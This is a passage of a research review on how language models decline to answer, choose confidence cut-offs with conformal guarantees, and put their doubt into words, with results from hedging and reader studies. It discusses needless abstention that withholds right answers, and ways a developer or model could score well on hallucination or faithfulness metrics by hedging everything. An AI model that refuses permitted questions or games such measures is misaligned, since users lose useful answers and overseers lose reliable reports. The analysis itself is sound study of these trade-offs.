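TruthRL was far better than the crude estimator at choosing which questions to decline, but no better than semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from more accurate answers. For every 100 questions it answered, it corrected about five more of the original model's answers than it made wrong.

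This suggests separating the two jobs. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only to answer correctly, with the two-way reward, and then added selective answering. They call the method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The table gives average error rates among the answers that each system released. Each row compares methods at equal coverage, but coverage differs between rows:

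| Abstention training method | That method | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, and R-Tuning both did worse than a cut-off on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did much better. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

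That lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS led by about 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. The methods therefore seem roughly equal in accuracy, with a possible advantage for TAPS on reasoning models.

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2 to 6 points in every setting, but it often made Llama's answer probabilities and semantic entropy less informative. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to each trained model. A developer who updates a model should likewise refit the estimator and choose the cut-off again.

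### A cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off chosen by eye promises nothing about future errors. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). It draws on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with labelled ones. The basic version needs n labelled questions that played no part in training, a confidence estimate, and a limit α on the error rate. At each possible cut-off, let k be the number of labelled questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. The developer picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies:

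(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose there are 99 labelled questions and the limit is 5%. Then k can be at most 4. The developer sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list, stopping just before the fifth wrong answer. If the fifth wrong answer is 61st on the list, with a confidence of 0.72, the system releases only answers with confidence above 0.72. On the labelled questions, it would have released 60 of the 99 answers, 4 of them wrong.

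The guarantee is that the next question has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer if it comes from the same source as the labelled ones. More exactly, the 100 questions must be exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely.

To prove this, suppose someone also labels the new question and finds the lowest cut-off that lets through at most 5 wrong answers among all 100. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of getting a wrong answer at that cut-off is at most 5%. The real cut-off lets through at most 4 wrong answers among the original 99, so it is at least as strict and cannot raise that chance.

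The 5% limit is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among released answers can be higher. In the example, 4 of the 60 released answers were wrong (6.7%), and the limit would allow about 8.3% if the system kept answering 60% of questions. A system that declines every question also satisfies the guarantee.

The probability is also an average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set could give a cut-off that lets through more than 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method is stricter on both points, because it limits the error rate among released answers and gives the chance that the limit fails.

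Neither guarantee holds in a new field. Suppose the 99 questions were about history and people start asking about law. The system is just as confident as before and still answers 60 questions in every 100, but now 20 of those answers are wrong, an error rate of 20%, which is four times the promised limit. The proof assumes that the new question could equally well have been any of the 100. A legal question could not have been one of the history questions, so the proof no longer applies, and labelling another 10,000 history questions wouldn't change that.

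Mixing the fields restores the guarantee only for the mixture as a whole. Suppose 90% of questions are about history and 10% are about law, and the system gives wrong answers to 2% of the history questions and 32% of the law questions. The overall rate is 5%, but someone who asks only about law gets no useful protection. A separate cut-off for law with a 5% limit would need at least 19 labelled legal questions. With fewer, the formula can't be satisfied even if there are no errors, so the system has to decline every legal question.

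### Which design suits which use

Selective answering gives the most control, because a company can move the cut-off without retraining the model. With abstention training, the answer rate is mostly fixed once training ends. Wei and colleagues raised TruthRL's abstention rate on CRAG from 15% to 34% by changing the reward for abstaining, but when Zhang and colleagues tried the same three rewards, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

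Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty.

Developers can recover some control by training several models and chaining them. The most cautious model tries each question first, and whenever a model declines, the next, bolder one tries. On MATH, a chain of four got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, averaging only 1.5 calls per problem. But the model trained with a penalty of 1 did nearly as well on its own, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the other three added little.

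Repeating a question can also get an answer from a model that abstained at first. Mohamadi and colleagues gave one model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers rose too. A user who keeps pressing "try again" would have much the same effect on a chatbot trained to abstain.

A model trained to abstain is the easiest to run, because it needs only one reply per question and no extra software. Anyone who downloads the model also benefits from this training, whereas a cut-off protects only people who use the system that applies it. Semantic entropy, as Zhang and colleagues computed it, needs ten extra answers per question. A probe takes almost no computation to run but requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model from another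 developer may not have. RLCR's written analysis of doubt made replies nearly three times as long as those of the model trained for correctness alone. Leaving out the analysis removed most of the extra length but raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09.

The best argument for abstention training may be how well it carries over to new questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, and no one had to label new questions or choose a new cut-off for other tests. TruthRL still reduced Llama's wrong answers on HotpotQA from 49% to 15% and raised its right ones from 45% to 52%, with retrieved documents in both cases. On the school mathematics problems that R-Tuning mostly declined, TruthRL got 85% right and declined only 3%.

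TruthRL was less successful on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. It declined about 69% of them, but half of the answers it gave were wrong. All these tests use questions with short, checkable answers, so they can't show how caution learned on general facts would carry over to advice on law or medicine.

Needless abstention is easier to find and correct with selective answering than with a model trained to abstain, because a selective system has already written the answer it withholds. A developer can grade a sample of withheld answers and lower the cut-off if too many were right. The system could also show a withheld answer with a warning, or send it to a person to check. A model trained to abstain leaves no answer to grade, and if asked to guess afterwards, it may not give the answer it would otherwise have given.

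For a system that covers many subjects, the strongest combination on this evidence is a model trained for accuracy and a confidence estimate and cut-off that are separate from the model. Training with a light error penalty makes sense for models that people will run without those additions. Conformal abstention suits a narrower service, such as one that answers billing questions for a single insurer, where staff can label a few hundred recent questions and the next week's will be much the same. The staff would need to label new questions whenever the insurer changed its policies, because the old ones would no longer resemble what customers ask.

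## Doubt put into words, and what readers do with it

A system that declines to answer whenever it is only 60% sure withholds more right answers than wrong ones. It could instead give the answer, say how unsure it is, and let the reader decide what to do. Whether that is better than declining depends on whether the stated doubt is genuine and readers respond to it sensibly.

### The case for hedging

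Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the fullest case for hedging. They limit it to factual questions with a clear right answer. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models separate their right answers from their wrong ones imperfectly.
2. Removing nearly all errors by abstaining therefore also removes many right answers.
3. A hedged answer keeps the information and warns the reader that it may be wrong.
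4. Models should therefore express, for each answer, as much doubt as they have. The name for this is faithful uncertainty.

For the first premise, they collect published AUROC values, which measure how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most of these values fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

They support the second with a simulation of a well-calibrated model that has an AUROC of 0.71 and gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers everything. To cut its errors to 5% of questions, it has to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is about 28%, and it only becomes negligible at about 0.95.

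The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. After discarding half its right answers, the simulated model answers about 41% of questions, and roughly one in eight of those answers is still wrong. Under the same simulated distributions, a stricter target of errors in only 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. That figure is only rough because it depends heavily on the shape of the curves at very high confidence.

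Some newer models may do better than this, as Gemini 4 Carbon's few errors on AA-Omniscience suggest. But the test can't show how many correct answers the model missed by declining to answer.

The third premise needs more support than it gets. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and two people ask for it. A wrong answer would cost one of them 1 point and the other 3, while a right one earns either of them 1. If both understand the hedge and act only when it pays, the expected scores are:

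| Cost of a wrong answer | System states the answer flatly, reader acts | System declines | System says "60%", reader decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging does at least as well as the other two policies for both people, because it leaves the decision to the person who knows the stakes. It can also help someone who won't act on a 60% chance but can check the answer, since looking up whether a film came out in 1938 is easier than finding its date from scratch.

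The benefit disappears if the second person misreads the hedge. Someone who takes "probably" to mean 80% will act on the answer and lose an average of 0.6 points, just as they would have without the hedge.

Yona and colleagues also propose using the word "hallucination" only for confident errors. That fits ordinary usage fairly well, but a developer could then lower a model's hallucination rate by adding hedges, without making more of its answers right. Anyone who counts hallucinations this way also needs to count all errors, hedged or not.

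Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that users like decisive answers, as the people who rate chatbots' replies seem to, by pointing out that a hedge can be limited to one date in a long reply or one line of code. Others think that models contain a better signal of truth, which researchers should keep looking for. Yona and colleagues welcome the search but doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact. Faithful uncertainty doesn't need such a signal, because it only requires a model's answers to reflect the model's own state.

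### How to measure faithfulness

Measuring faithfulness takes two numbers for each claim in a reply. The first is the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the question again many times:

conf(A) = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict claim A

The second is decisiveness, dec(A), the probability that a reader would give to the claim after reading how the model worded it. A language model usually estimates this. The faithfulness of a reply is then:

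faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over the claims in the reply

The reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims. Suppose repeated answers never contradict the first and contradict the second 30% of the time. If the wording conveys 100% confidence in the first and 50% in the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the faithfulness is 0.9.

Unlike calibration, this formula doesn't account for whether answers are right. Suppose model F gives the same answer every time it is asked a question and always sounds certain, but only 60 of its 100 answers are right. Model G presents every answer as 70% likely to be right. On half its questions, it always gives the same answer when asked again and is always right. On the other half, its answers recur 40% of the time and are right 40% of the time.

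| Model | Right | Calibration error of its wording | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| G | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

F is perfectly faithful but badly misleading. Yona and colleagues call errors like F's "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. G is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell from its wording which answers are safe and which are doubtful.

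F also reveals a weakness in the goal itself. Decisiveness is how likely a reader thinks the claim is to be *true*, but F compares it with how often the model would *repeat* the claim. A reader who sees "I'm 90% sure" will expect the answer to be right nine times in ten. If the model repeats itself more often than it is right, a faithful reply will mislead that reader.

Papers also use the term "faithfulness" differently. Yeh and colleagues use it to mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, so their scores measure something else.

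To compare models, researchers average faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence and call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). Without even averaging, a model that was nearly always confident could score well by always sounding certain. A model that always sounds certain has a cMFG of 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 over the range from 0 to 1.

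Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording is independent of its confidence, but a model that words every answer as an even bet can score higher. Its faithfulness is 1 − |0.5 − v|, where v is its confidence, and this averages 0.75. In principle, a model could therefore get a respectable score by hedging everything equally, which faithful uncertainty is supposed to prevent. A cMFG below 0.75 is weak evidence unless the study also reports whether wording and confidence rise and fall together.

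### What prompting and training achieve

The measure comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which found that models answered decisively even when they were uncertain. When asked to express doubt, they hedged some answers, but often not the ones they were uncertain about.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and 10 sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The best simple instruction for each set raised this to between 0.50 and 0.62. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated in most models. Two methods for making confidence match accuracy lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57, one to 0.21 and the other to 0.13.

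Their remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a system prompt that a language model writes from a template. The most successful version describes the system as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. It raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction.

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested which part of the prompt mattered by removing the description of self-awareness and keeping the phrases for expressing doubt. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a plain request to express doubt, about 0.68 with the phrases and 0.75 with the full prompt. Across the four models tested this way, the phrases alone accounted for between half and three quarters of the gain. Much of the problem may therefore have been that the models had too few ways to sound unsure.

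Human judges preferred the MetaFaith replies to those written with the plain request 83% of the time. This measures which replies people liked, not whether the replies helped them make better decisions.

Later work trains the model instead. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had small open models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched the agreement between repeated answers. They also asked the model to predict how faithful its scores were. When a reply was more faithful than the others in its group, they multiplied its advantage in faithfulness by:

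1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

A reply counts double if the model predicted its faithfulness perfectly. If the prediction was off by 0.4, the factor is still 1.84, so the penalty for a poor prediction is mild. Another model then rewrites the scores as ordinary phrases to suit the audience.

They used a revised cMFG that averages only over the range of confidence a model actually shows:

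| Model | Faithfulness | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% |
| GPT-5 with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

The trained Llama's scores matched its internal confidence at both high and low levels, so it wasn't just using one middling phrase. But it still got most questions wrong, and most people would be better off asking Gemini. The full method improved faithfulness, but it left Llama's internal confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right than ordinary reinforcement learning did (a Brier score of 0.26 versus 0.20, where lower is better).

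The same study found that MetaFaith prompts lowered accuracy by three percentage points for Llama and four for Qwen3 8B. In the original MetaFaith study, accuracy mostly did not fall.

### When hedging becomes a habit

Hedges are useless if a model attaches them to everything. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to reason step by step come close to doing this. The study compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and scored each step of the reasoning.

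After this training, Qwen2.5 7B's average decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58. The model wrote much more hesitation and self-correction, but one estimate of its internal confidence in its steps barely changed, going from 0.91 to 0.93. A user who reads the chain of thought could easily mistake the hesitant style for real doubt.

MetaFaith prompts didn't help. Across the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, such prompts improved accuracy and left average faithfulness about the same.

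They also measured internal confidence in three ways and got different results for the same text. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when they estimated confidence from word probabilities, but only 0.10 when they estimated it from repeated sampling. This is a problem for the case for faithful uncertainty, which assumes that a model has an internal state it could report. If measured confidence depends on the method, a developer has to choose which kind of confidence the words should express. For advice, the sensible choice is the kind that best predicts whether the answer is right.

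### What "probably" means

A model that hedges for good reason may still use hedging words inconsistently. It could use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be informative, as long as the word always reflected the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged a model's internal confidence across the sentences where it used that phrase, then checked how well the average predicted its confidence elsewhere.

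For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set and by 0.26 for questions from a different set. So someone who has learned what "likely" means in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions can't assume it means the same in its answers to mathematics questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly consistent about whether to hedge at all, but much less consistent about the order of the hedging phrases, such as whether "possibly" is weaker than "probably". Its rankings on different sets had an average correlation of 0.86 when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and 0.39 when they left it out.

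Human readers also differ in how they interpret expressions of doubt. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Yeh and colleagues deal with this by giving each phrase a spread of probabilities rather than a single one. Two phrases might both average 65%, with readers agreeing closely about one and disagreeing widely about the other. A system can then choose the phrase whose average and spread both fit. The probabilities in their phrase list came from language models acting as readers, so a developer would need to check them with human readers.

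### Experiments on readers

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the system's replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more answers right. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

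Changing a few words made people's own answers more accurate. The result applies to people who read a hedge on a medical question, and they may stop noticing such phrases if they see them every day.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied what readers infer when a model doesn't hedge, in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates came closer to its actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

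This supports the third premise in the case for hedging, since readers did get information from the wording. It also suggests that a hedge may lose some of its effect when three paragraphs of fluent explanation follow it.

The reliability of a model's stated confidence also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o expressed near certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its phrasing also followed local habits of speech. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak ones like "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

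They then recruited bilingual speakers and used 60 very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Participants saw each question with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer. This isolated the effect of the wording, because participants had no answer to judge.

People relied heavily on confident wording in every language. They were also more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that readers take them less as a warning. The model's more cautious wording in Japanese therefore gave its users little extra protection. A developer who translates "I think it's" word for word may not get the same effect on readers.

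Rathi and colleagues also report an earlier finding that people rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on answers with a phrase like "I'm certain". An answer without such a phrase therefore conveys high confidence, whether or not the model's developer intended it to.

All these experiments showed readers an answer, or the start of one. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a system hands a case to a person. The system sorted photographs from wildlife cameras and deferred to people when its prediction was unreliable. The researchers varied whether people knew the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction.

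Withholding the doubtful answer was better here because people could do the task alone. Anyone can look at a photograph and judge whether it shows an animal, and a doubtful guess from a machine may distort that judgement. Hedging still makes sense when people can't answer alone. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Kiribati is has no judgement to distort, and a hedged answer gives them something to check.

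### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible results of an uncertain question. A confident right answer came first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking puts declining between the two kinds of hedged answer, so it can't by itself settle when to hedge. If a hedged right answer is worth h points more than no answer and a hedged wrong one w points less, hedging pays when the chance of being right is above:

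w / (h + w)

This has the same form as the threshold for plain answers. A good hedge makes readers less likely to act on the error, which makes w small, so the system can offer hedged answers that it should never state flatly.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec add a useful rule of thumb that the model should mention its doubt when doing so would or should change what the user does. By that test, a model that is 95% sure of its answer can simply give a film's release date but should mention its doubt about a child's medicine dose.

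Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Researchers measure these two things separately, and the second is nearly the definition of faithfulness. The constitution also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty, which rules out one kind of routine hedging.

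A model can fall short of its developer's written rules. OpenAI added its rule of thumb several months before it released GPT-5, yet the model scored only 0.61 for faithfulness, even with a prompt designed to help.

### Choosing what to say

When a system isn't sure, it should first work out why. Yona and colleagues point out that "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" call for different replies, although both might come with the same confidence score. If the question leaves something out, the system should ask for it instead of hedging. If the system can search, low confidence is a reason to do so before replying.

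If the system still has only a doubtful answer, hedging suits questions where readers have different amounts at stake or can check the answer themselves, which covers much of what people ask chatbots. The evidence favours a first-person phrase placed next to the doubtful claim, as in "I think the film came out in 1938, but I'm not sure of the year." It also favours using only a few levels of doubt, because current models don't reliably distinguish "possibly" from "probably" and readers don't agree on the difference either. The rest of the reply should be short, and claims the system is sure of should carry no hedge, or readers will learn to ignore all hedges.

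A number is better than words when somebody will compare it with a threshold, as when a company decides which contracts a lawyer should read. It removes the ambiguity of words, but it looks precise even when it is wrong, so the developer should first check it against right and wrong answers in the same field. The user needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. Even a faithful score of how often the model would repeat its answer doesn't measure that, so it belongs in the developer's records.

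Declining is better when a doubtful answer would do more harm than good however the system words it. This can happen when the answer goes straight to another program, such as one that pays invoices, and that program can't take a word like "probably" into account. It can also happen when the user must decide something at once, such as how much medicine to give a child tonight, with no way to check the answer, and the system's confidence is well below what the stakes require. The third case is when the system passes the question to someone who can judge it independently. The wildlife experiment suggests telling that person that the system was unsure, but withholding its guess until they have made their own.

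In the second case the parent still needs to know the dose, so the system should name a better source. It should do this whenever another source is more likely than the system to be right and the user can reach it in time. For example, it could reply, "A pharmacist can work this out from her weight, and the package leaflet has a table." The parent then knows whom to ask, what to have ready and where to look if the pharmacy is closed.
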